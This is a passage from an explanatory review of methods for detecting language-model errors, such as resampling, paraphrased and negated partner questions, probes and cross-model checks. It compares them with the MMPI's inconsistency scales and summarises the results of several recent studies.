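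Most models were about as consistent as the people when the researchers reworded the items, which is encouraging for same-meaning pairs like VRIN's. The exceptions were mainly small models, such as Gemma 3 1B and 4B on the racism questionnaire. Reversing the order of the answer scale reduced consistency far more. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism one. Jung and colleagues say this agrees with Shu and colleagues' findings, although most models in the earlier study stayed fairly consistent when only two options swapped places.

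People seem to be much less sensitive to option order than language models are. In the experiment with conscientiousness and grades, the order made only one significant difference to how well personality scores predicted behavior, and that difference disappeared after thorough screening for carelessness. The MMPI therefore has no reason to vary the order of its options, but an inconsistency scale for models would need to, because otherwise a model that always picks the first option would look the same as one that always says "true".

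### Steady answers in a different order

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) examines how much models' ratings change when the questions come in a different order. Twenty-three models rated 71 items from two personality questionnaires on a scale from 1 to 5, in 250 random orders. Larger models gave steadier ratings, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3.

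The researchers call this substantial instability. For scale, a model that rated an item 4 in nine of ten orders and 3 in the tenth would have a standard deviation of 0.3. The researchers give no comparable figure for people who take the same test repeatedly, so their results don't show that large models are less stable than people.

Two of their other findings cast more doubt on whether better items or better models would fix the problem. The researchers rewrote items that made little sense for a chatbot, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but ratings of the new items were no steadier. Reasoning before answering generally made the ratings *less* steady, even though most models became more certain, assigning higher probabilities to the ratings they gave.

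Question order affected the ratings only when the model could see its earlier questions and answers, so an engineer can avoid the problem by asking each question in a new conversation. Rewording is harder to avoid, because a paired question has to differ from the original. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, rewording increased the variation beyond what reordering had caused.

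### Consistent scores that predict the wrong behavior

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores on the three questionnaires predicted what the models do. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, and advised people facing moral dilemmas.

The questionnaire scores did not predict the models' behavior, even though they were related to one another as expected. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, and two other expected relationships held. But the correlations between scores and behavior were weak or negative for the moral values and clearly negative for sexism and racism. The models that wrote the most sexist letters tended to have the lowest sexism scores.

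The comparison covered only 12 models, several of them from the same families, so a correlation weaker than about 0.58 could easily be due to chance. Still, the researchers offer the plausible explanation that a direct question about women may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the models' answers resemble those of people who present themselves too favorably, even if the cause is different. An inconsistency index wouldn't detect this, because a model can deny sexist views consistently. McGrath and colleagues also found little evidence that validity scales help with this kind of distortion.

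Wrong factual answers are a different matter, since a model that misstates a birthday usually has no safety rule telling it to.

### Norms from the wrong population

MMPI cutoffs, such as a VRIN score of 80, are based on ordinary people's answers, so they don't show what is ordinary for a model. Tosato and colleagues found that as models grew larger, their scores for traits such as agreeableness moved outside the usual human range. Human norms can therefore make a model look abnormal when it answers as models of its size usually do.

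Infrequency scales have an even more basic problem, because a chatbot that agrees with "I have never brushed my teeth" is answering accurately. Speed avoided this by having GPT-3.5 pretend to be human, but the test then partly measures how well the model pretends.

Item pairs may not carry over either, since test developers choose them partly by how people's answers correlate. Jung and colleagues cite studies by Peereboom and others and by Sühr and others, which used factor analysis to see which personality items group together in models' answers. The groupings were arbitrary and didn't match those found in people. So two statements that form a good pair for people may be almost unrelated for a model.

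Researchers could try to solve this by collecting norms from models, but it isn't clear what would count as a sample. If each model is one respondent, there are too few models. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.60 between two items is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8, and models from the same developer are hardly independent. Researchers can instead have one model play many invented people, as Vasiliuk and colleagues did. Serapio-García and others found good reliability and validity in 8 of 18 models this way, but Jung and colleagues point out that such results may depend on which characters the researchers invent.

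### Can engineers recalibrate the scales?

Sceptics doubt that better items alone would solve these problems. A scale calibrated on one model and one prompt may fail when either changes. The MMPI-2's norms lasted for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months. And if a model handles "not" badly, its contradictions may reflect trouble with negation more than ignorance of the answer.

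Supporters of borrowing the scales can reply that psychologists recalibrate them too. The developers of the short adolescent MMPI selected new pairs instead of assuming that the adult ones would work. Engineers can recalibrate much faster, because a model can answer thousands of test questions without a break.

Engineers also don't need human norms to recognize a contradiction between factual answers. "Was Kalai born before July?" and "Was Kalai born in July or later?" can't both have the answer "yes", whoever is answering. This makes factual pairs much easier to transfer to language models than personality items, which are related partly because of how people happen to respond. Engineers do still have to measure how often a model contradicts itself when it knows the answer.

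Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a paired question produces a contradiction for 10% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The check flags 180 answers, of which 100, or 56%, are wrong. If the model instead handles negation so badly that it contradicts itself on 40% of its correct answers, the check flags 420 answers, of which only 24% are wrong, barely above the 20% error rate for all its answers. An engineer would therefore have to test each model on questions with known answers to find out whether the pairs are useful for it.

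## Wrong answers that a model repeats every time

Resampling can't find errors that a model repeats every time, so the case for paired questions depends largely on how common those errors are. If resampling already finds most errors, engineers have little reason to write and test paired questions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted repeated errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer to a trivia or science question, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and checked whether all of them meant the same as the first. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

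Semantic entropy doesn't detect wrong answers that a model repeats every time. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for repeated ones. The AUROC for repeated errors is below 0.5 because their entropy is about 0, the lowest possible, while some right answers vary a little and so have higher entropy. For example, if 90% of right answers also have an entropy of 0, and each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.45.

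A detector's overall AUROC is the average over all the wrong answers, so it depends on what share of them the model repeats every time. With these figures, it would be 0.84 if the model repeated a tenth of its errors and 0.67 if it repeated half.

### Why more samples don't help

Every sample is a draw from the same set of probabilities, so even an unlimited number of samples would reveal only those probabilities. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, the wrong answer will almost certainly be the most common in 1,000 samples. If it gives the wrong answer every time, taking more samples only produces the same answer again.

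Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether independent sampling fully explains agreement on wrong answers. For each question, they estimated how often a model gives each answer, simulated independent draws at those rates, and compared the result with a separate batch of real samples. In five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, the simulation reproduced practically all the agreement. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and 59% to 78% on AIME (competition mathematics). The remainder may come from differences between the batches, which different people collected with their own prompts.

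### Four kinds of error

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by how much a model's samples agree and by the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. The scheme also predicts which detectors can find each kind of error. One type of detector is a judge, a language model that rates whether an answer is correct.

| Kind of error | Agreement between samples | Token probability | Detectors that can find it |
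|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Low | High | Resampling, judge |
| Entrenched | High | High | Judge from another provider |
| Confabulation | Low | Low | Resampling, token probability, judge |
| Knotted | High | Low | Token probability, judge |

Drift and Knotted errors can occur even though a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.95 should repeat it 95% of the time. If each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model looks confident at every step, but the whole sequence has a probability of only 0.35. A model can also express the same wrong answer in many ways, each of them improbable.

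Chauhan tested three models on four sets of about 500 questions, sampling five answers per question at a temperature of 1. The table shows, in order, the AUROC of the best of six resampling methods, the best of five token-probability methods and the best of four judges.

| Questions | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.63 |
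| HaluEval (chosen to provoke errors) | 0.66 / 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.54 |
| PopQA (well-known and obscure subjects) | 0.67 / 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.73 |
| SelfAware (unanswerable questions) | 0.59 / 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.50 / 0.51 / 0.53 |

On TriviaQA, resampling's AUROC fell from 0.81 with Llama-3-8B to about 0.65 with the two stronger models. Going by the AUROCs from Tan and colleagues, a rise in repeated errors from about a sixth of all errors to just over half would produce a drop of about this size, though those AUROCs come from other models. On PopQA, however, resampling worked better with the stronger models, so it doesn't always get worse as models improve.

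Chauhan counts right and wrong answers together in each category, but the figures still give a minimum for the wrong ones. On HaluEval, 74% of GPT-4o's answers were above the cutoff for high agreement, and 30% of its answers were right. So at least 44% of its answers were wrong and consistent, which is at least 63% of its errors. The same calculation gives at least 67% for Gemini and 49% for Llama. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the grading accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer nearly word for word.

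The results for unanswerable questions are weaker evidence. The software counted an answer as right only if it contained a listed phrase such as "I don't know", so it marked about 90% of answers as fabrications, possibly including some that explained the problem in other words. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the best resampling method was an exact text match that gave practically every answer the same score, so its AUROC was 0.50. Chauhan also used that score to classify the answers, which put all of them in the two high-agreement categories. The finding that about 70% of these answers were Entrenched therefore doesn't show that the models repeated themselves.

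### More confident errors after tuning

AI companies turn a pretrained base model into a chatbot with further training, often called instruction tuning. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last two columns show what share of the answers that met this threshold were wrong.

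| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Wrong when confident, base | Wrong when confident, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times | 4% | 23% |

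The increase is partly because tuned models give confident answers more often, including correct ones. But the tuned models were also wrong on 11% to 26% of their confident answers, while the base models were wrong on 3% to 4%, about what a probability of 0.95 or more implies. The exact multiples are uncertain, since Qwen3-8B's increase is 10 times instead of 35 in a separate comparison in the same paper.

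The increase happens over several stages of training. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model for one openly documented chatbot, made 63 confident errors. Training on example answers raised the number to 258, training on people's or models' preferences between answers raised it to 621, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 852.

Huang and colleagues then resampled the confident errors ten times at a temperature of 0.7. They report that 68.4% of Mistral-7B's were rigid, meaning that resampling reproduced the same wrong answer. An appendix describes these percentages as shares of individual samples, which fits the other data better than reading them as shares of errors repeated in all ten samples. At a temperature of 0.2, the figure is 94.2% and the average entropy is 0.18. If 94.2% of the errors had been repeated in all ten samples, their entropy would be 0 and the others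 would need to average 3.1, but the entropy of ten answers can't exceed 2.30 nats. The share repeated in all ten samples at 0.7 is therefore probably lower than 68.4%.

Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the figure to 44%, but the right answer still appeared in only 12% of samples, and the AUROC of agreement barely rose, from 0.535 to 0.548.

The paper also reports that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones. The 0.51 can hardly apply to all questions, because the tuned models Wang and Zhang tested scored between 0.69 and 0.82. It more likely covers only confident answers, for which Huang and colleagues found similar AUROCs for plain agreement. Confident errors made up 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors, so resampling could still catch many of the rest.

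### Are larger and newer models different?

The models in that study have 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models. Researchers have less data on frontier models, but several 2026 studies found the same problem.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but the model was about as accurate. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. A smaller check found similar overconfidence in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

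Strong models can also make few errors that resampling would catch. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the entrance exam for American law schools. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each missed only two of 77 questions on an official test, and the leading models repeated their few errors in all five samples. On 1,037 practice questions, taking the most common of five answers corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers.

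Consistency is still some evidence that a model is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right more often when they approached a task the same way each time. But in about 70% of the consistent failures examined, the model had confidently committed to a wrong answer.

Reasoning before answering may be one cause of repeated wrong answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else about each model. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives four wrong answers and three are the same, three of the six pairs match, so the probability is 0.5. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter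 model on a set of mathematics problems.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model may make fewer repeated errors in total, even though each one is harder to detect by resampling.

### Wrong despite knowing the answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it has learned a misconception, lacks the information and gives a default answer, or fails to use information it has. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) isolated the last case.

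They first asked each question six times and kept those that the model answered correctly every time. Then they put these questions in a different context, such as a child asking for help with a school project or two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test. The models now got some of the questions wrong, and for between 10% and 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also tried three ways of withholding uncertain answers, and the one based on sampling let the most errors through.

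Of all the confident errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on TriviaQA in either context, 27% occurred in both, compared with about 4% expected by chance, so the errors were not purely random. But the researchers chose contexts that cause errors, and their largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show how often models repeat confident errors in ordinary use.

If a model has learned the right answer but fails to give it, a change of context can produce that answer, so there is reason to expect rewording the question to help. Rewording is less promising for a misconception, because the model has learned the wrong answer as if it were true. Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors may come from misconceptions in the training text, but they did not test this.

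A model that doesn't know an answer can still repeat the same wrong one if the question has an obvious default. Chauhan found that when GPT-4o and Gemini were asked about an obscure person's occupation, they sometimes answered "politician" every time. Without such a default, missing knowledge should make a model's guesses vary, as they did for Kalai's birthday.

Huang and colleagues examined confident errors by ranking every token the model could have produced first and checking where the right answer's first token fell. Its median rank was 5 or 6 on TriviaQA, which covers more common facts than PopQA. On PopQA, the median rank was 16 for one model and 42 for the other. This suggests that models often have some knowledge of the right answer for common facts, but weaker knowledge of it or none for obscure ones. A high rank doesn't prove knowledge, though, since a plausible guess would also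 rank high.

### What other signals can still show

Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with detectors that use other information. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize errors from a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. For these results, the researchers trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other.

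| Detector | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own judgment of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Token probabilities can reveal differences too small for a few samples to show. If a model's answer to one question has a probability of 0.96 and its answer to another has a probability of 0.9999, ten samples will all agree 66% of the time for the first and 99.9% of the time for the second. Engineers with access to the probabilities can tell the two apart from one sample of each.

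The gain is limited. Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's final next-token probabilities for answers that already had a probability of at least 0.95. This entropy had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for agreement between samples. Discarding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy from 75% to 78% for Mistral and from 74% to 79% for Qwen.

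Token probabilities can also mislead. In Althoubi's experiments with the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability predicted a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong one when it was on. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that agreement between samples predicted failures much better than token uncertainty from a single answer. Combining the two seemed to help slightly and required no extra computation.

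Hidden states carry more information. In a tuned version of Mistral-7B, probes on the middle and later layers separated confident errors from confident right answers with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80. But training a probe requires labeled examples and access to the model's internals, and the probe may fail on a new kind of question. Chauhan trained probes on Llama-3-8B's trivia answers and tested them on unanswerable questions. The best probe, on an early layer, scored 0.63, and the one on the last layer scored 0.43.

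A second model can help because it often doesn't share the first one's errors. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same one only 9.6% of the time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a model's samples are to one another and subtracted their similarity to other models' answers. If a model's samples have a similarity of 1.0 to one another and 0.4 to other models' answers, the score is 0.6. Two samples from each of five models take about as much compute as ten from one, provided the models are of similar size.

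The score separated right answers from wrong ones best when the first model's samples varied least. To save money, Xue and colleagues proposed skipping the second model in just those cases, but this would miss most repeated errors.

But models from different companies share some errors. Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, at least for the two smaller pairs of models. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. When two models share an error, consulting the second makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

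## Whether paired questions expose errors that repetition hides

An engineer can check a repeated answer without a second model by asking the same model a related question. If a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the engineer can ask it in a new conversation where Australia's national parliament meets. If it says Canberra, that would cast doubt on the first answer, however often the model repeats it. This paired-question check is the closest AI counterpart to the MMPI's inconsistency scales, VRIN and TRIN.

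### Six kinds of partner question

The table shows six ways to question the answer "Sydney". None of them requires the engineer to know the right answer.

| Kind | Partner question | Reply that conflicts with "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which city serves as Australia's capital? | Canberra |
| Negation | Is it true that Sydney is not the capital of Australia? | Yes |
| Reversal | Sydney is the capital of which country? | None |
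| Consequence | In which city does Australia's national parliament meet? | Canberra |
| Indirect question | What part does Sydney play in Australia's government? | It is only a state capital |
| Self-verdict | Is "Sydney" the right answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | No |

The paraphrase works like a VRIN pair and the negation like a TRIN pair. In both cases, a contradiction proves that at least one of the two replies is wrong. The consequence question is less reliable. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but the Dutch parliament meets in The Hague, so asking where parliament meets would cast doubt on a correct answer about the capital.

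A model may answer a question correctly and still fail the reversed version, because models trained on "A is B" can fail to learn "B is A", according to research cited in *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Negation also confused many of the older models that Shu and colleagues tested.

There is probably a trade-off. A close paraphrase is likely to trigger the same mistake as the original question. A more distant question may draw on other information, but it has a weaker logical link to the answer. This is an inference, since no study described here compares all six kinds.

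### SAC3: the same question in other words

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, describe a model that said 3691 is not prime because 7 and 13 divide it. The number is prime, but the model said "not prime" again each time they repeated the question. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the model said yes.

The SAC3 method automates this. The model writes ten paraphrases of a question, discards any that ask something different, and answers each of the rest once. It then compares each paraphrase and its answer with the original question and answer, and the score is the share that don't match. The comparison has to include the questions because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

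In an extended version, a second model also answers the original question and the paraphrases. The table shows AUROCs for GPT-3.5's answers to two sets of 250 open-ended questions, with Guanaco-33B as the second model.

| Questions | Resampling | Paraphrases | Second model | Paraphrases and second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
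| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.772 |

Paraphrasing alone added about 0.07 on both sets. It added between 0.05 and 0.08 when the researchers tested GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 instead of GPT-3.5. The second model helped more than paraphrasing on HotpotQA and less on Natural Questions, and using both was no better than using the more helpful one alone.

These AUROCs cover all errors, whether or not the model repeats them. Two narrower tests are more informative about repeated errors. One has 500 questions about whether a number is prime, and the other has 500 about whether a US state ever had a senator who attended a particular college. The researchers attached a wrong answer to each question and counted how many of these answers each method flagged. Resampling flagged 48% of the wrong answers about primes and 30% of those about senators, while paraphrasing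 flagged 93% and 97%.

Resampling missed a wrong answer when most of the ten samples agreed with it, so its misses were mostly errors that the model tends to repeat. Paraphrasing caught at least 87% of the errors that resampling missed for primes, and at least 96% for senators. These minimums assume that resampling also missed every error that paraphrasing missed.

The design of the two sets weakens this evidence. Every number in the first set is prime, so the right answer is always "yes", and in the second set it is always "no". A model that said "yes" to every paraphrase about primes without checking the numbers would contradict all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, so it would get a perfect score through fixed responding. The researchers could have ruled this out by including numbers that aren't prime.

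SAC3 needs as many new answers as resampling ten times does, plus one call to write the paraphrases and ten calls to check them. Gains were small beyond five paraphrases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using two to four to save money.

### MetaQA: restatements and negations

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) also uses statements of opposite meaning. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers who don't know what a program should output can still check whether its outputs are correctly related to each other. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same result for x and π − x.

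MetaQA starts with a short answer from the model. The model then writes several restatements of the answer and several negations. In separate calls, it judges whether each statement is true, replying "yes", "no" or "not sure". Rejecting a restatement or accepting a negation counts as 1, the opposite replies count as 0, and "not sure" counts as 0.5. MetaQA flags the answer if the average score is at least 0.5.

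In one example, a model answered that people use about 10% of their brains, a common myth. Most of its resampled answers repeated the myth, so SelfCheckGPT gave the answer a score of only 0.2. MetaQA gave it 0.75, because the model rejected restatements of the myth and accepted most of the negations. One supposed negation, that 90% of the brain is typically unused, actually restated the myth. The researchers list such mistakes as a weakness of MetaQA.

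MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT were tested on four models with three sets of questions. One set, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. On these, MetaQA flagged 46% of GPT-4o's errors, and 74% of its flags were correct. SelfCheckGPT flagged 22% of the errors, and 62% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o got about 18% of the questions wrong, so MetaQA caught roughly 67 errors with 24 false alarms, while SelfCheckGPT caught roughly 32 errors with 20 false alarms.

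The comparison was probably unfair to SelfCheckGPT, because Yang and colleagues report running every model at a temperature of 0.1. An answer that has a probability of 0.60 at a temperature of 1, with rivals at 0.30 and 0.10, comes up 99.9% of the time at 0.1, so resampling would show almost no disagreement. Resampling at an ordinary temperature may therefore catch many of the errors that only MetaQA caught, and they give no separate results for errors that persist at higher temperatures.

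MetaQA used 14 to 16 times as many tokens as a plain answer, compared with 18 to 22 times for SelfCheckGPT. Ten statements per answer gave a good balance between token use and accuracy.

MetaQA's score also doesn't distinguish false answers from a habit of always saying "yes" or "no". If a model says "yes" to everything, all its restatements count as 0 and all its negations as 1. With equal numbers of each, every answer would score 0.5 and MetaQA would flag it. The same would happen with a model that always says "no". Engineers could help separate these problems by also counting how often a model accepts both a statement and its negation, as TRIN does for people.

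### Questions about key facts

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a method that questions each claim in a long answer separately. Software first picks out names, dates and other key facts in each sentence. A small language model then writes a question for each fact, and the model under test answers it. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the new answer matches the original text.

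In one example, a model wrote that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked separately for the years, it correctly gave 1978, 1986 and 2022.

If the answers match, ConFactCheck also checks the token probabilities of the new answer and flags the fact if the model was nearly undecided between its top five tokens. This second step isn't a paired question, so the contributions of the two steps need to be distinguished. The table shows areas under the precision-recall curve for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

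| Questions and model | SelfCheckGPT | SAC3 | Key-fact questions alone | Key-fact questions and token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA, Llama | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| WebQA, Qwen | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

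The full method beat SelfCheckGPT in three of these six comparisons and tied in one. On a set of biographies not in the table, it lost with both models. The questions alone beat SelfCheckGPT only once, by 0.02, so most of the method's advantage comes from the token probabilities. Questions about randomly chosen words worked almost as well as questions about carefully chosen key facts.

SAC3 did worse than SelfCheckGPT in five of the six comparisons, although its developers had found that it beat resampling. SAC3 used only 5 samples here, while SelfCheckGPT used 20. Gupta and colleagues also mention using preset cutoffs for SAC3, which would lower its score if they converted its results to "yes" or "no" before the comparison. Even so, the benefit of paraphrasing is less certain than the 2023 results suggest.

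ConFactCheck's main advantage is that it needs fewer calls, averaging 3.8 per answer compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. The reduction in time was proportionally smaller. With Llama, the average check took 9.5 seconds, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT. Like the other two papers, this one doesn't report results for repeated errors separately.

### The model's verdict on its own answer

For every partner question in MetaQA, the model judges a restatement or negation of its own answer. Yang and colleagues compared the method only with SelfCheckGPT, so it isn't clear whether judging ten statements works better than asking the model once if its answer is right.

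Tan and colleagues tested that single question on repeated errors. They measured the probability a model gives to the word "True" when it judges its own answer. This worked better than semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.72 for trivia and 0.61 for science questions. Although the science result is weak, this is the most direct evidence that a partner question can help expose repeated errors.

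A model's verdict on its own answer can also be wrong, so *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdict as a second answer that needs checking. If the verdict is that the answer is right, the two are either both correct or both wrong. If the verdict is that the answer is wrong, exactly one of the two is correct.

They use this rule to train two detectors on a model's internal signals, one to judge the answer and one to judge the verdict. Training penalizes the detectors when their predictions break the rule. After training, only the first detector is needed, so the check requires no extra question. But like other probes, this detector needs labeled examples and access to the model's internals.

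For one of their models, the plain verdict correctly classified 71% of trivia answers and 59% of answers to real Google searches, compared with 82% and 73% for SelfCheckGPT. Together with the results from Tan and colleagues, this suggests that engineers should resample first and ask for a verdict only when the samples agree. No study here tests that combination on repeated errors.

A second model, even a small one, can improve detection further. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on the repeated errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on science questions, adding the hidden states of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the probe's AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.879. Chauhan concluded that detecting confident repeated errors requires a judge from another provider. But none of the 15 detectors in that comparison used a paraphrase, a reversal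 or a consequence question, so the results can't rule out that these would work too.

### What would happen with 1,000 answers?

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. When resampled, it repeats all of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones every time, so resampling catches the other 120 wrong answers. An engineer then asks a partner question about each of the remaining 880 answers.

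If the partner questions contradict 30% of the repeated errors and 5% of the right answers, they add 24 correct flags and 40 false alarms. The added flags are still useful, even though most are wrong, because 38% of the flagged answers are errors, compared with 9% of the 880 answers.

The table shows how the result depends on the two rates, which are invented for illustration.

| Repeated errors contradicted | Right answers contradicted | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
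|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 24 | 8 | 75% |
| 30% | 5% | 24 | 40 | 38% |
| 30% | 15% | 24 | 120 | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 4 | 40 | 9% |

In the last row, the check contradicts errors and right answers equally often, so it does no better than picking answers at random. The check is informative only when it contradicts errors more often than right answers. Because right answers are ten times as common as repeated errors here, a small change in how often the check contradicts right answers makes a big difference.

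Whether 40 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system handles flagged answers. If it withholds them, users lose 40 good answers to avoid 24 bad ones. If it checks them against a reliable source, it has to check 64 answers instead of 880.

A second partner question could be used either to reduce false alarms or to catch more errors. If it had the same rates as the first and its contradictions were independent of the first one's, flagging only answers that *both* questions contradict would give about 7 correct flags and 2 false alarms. Flagging answers that *either* contradicts would give about 41 correct flags and 78 false alarms. However, two paraphrases are unlikely to be independent, since a model that makes a mistake on one will often make the same mistake on the other.

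### False beliefs that fit together

Someone who sincerely but wrongly thinks they are a good listener might agree that they pay attention when others speak and disagree that they often interrupt. Their VRIN and TRIN scores would both be normal, because their answers don't contradict each other. Neither scale can detect a false belief that the person applies consistently.

The same limit applies to models. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that the national parliament meets there, its replies will be consistent but wrong. It will also reject the statement that Sydney is not the capital, so a check for fixed responding will find nothing. Ermilova and colleagues note that checks for self-contradiction have the same limit, because many false answers don't involve any.

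A partner question therefore exposes an error only if the model has some information that conflicts with its answer. The model had such information about the brain myth, which it repeated when answering a question but rejected when asked to judge the claim.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) study errors of this kind in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In one example, they asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model chose him anyway. The researchers suggest that the record label is more strongly linked to Clapton in the training text, and that this link outweighed the second condition.

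To test this explanation, the researchers trained three models on facts about invented people and varied how often some facts appeared. When a fact appeared more often with one person, questions that mentioned it pushed the models more strongly towards that person. The effect was small in one model.

Their detector removes the word or phrase that most affects the model's choice, then asks again. If the first answer was wrong, the model often switches to the right one. If the first answer was right, the model tends to become unsure. The detector had an AUROC of up to 0.910 on questions about scientists for which the model had shown that it knew the relevant facts. Tong and colleagues say that when the model has learned something false, methods that check outside evidence are the most useful.

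It is hard to say how common such coherent false beliefs are. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice questions and changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or of the worked examples. They counted an error as persistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer.

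Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent. On a set of medical questions, many more errors varied. But one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, kept choosing tetracycline for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, even though this antibiotic has known risks in pregnancy. Shuffling the options didn't change its choice.

These results don't show how many of the errors a real partner question would expose. On TruthfulQA, for instance, the researchers changed only the order of the worked examples. A model that gives the same wrong answer after the reordering might still contradict itself when asked about a consequence of that answer.

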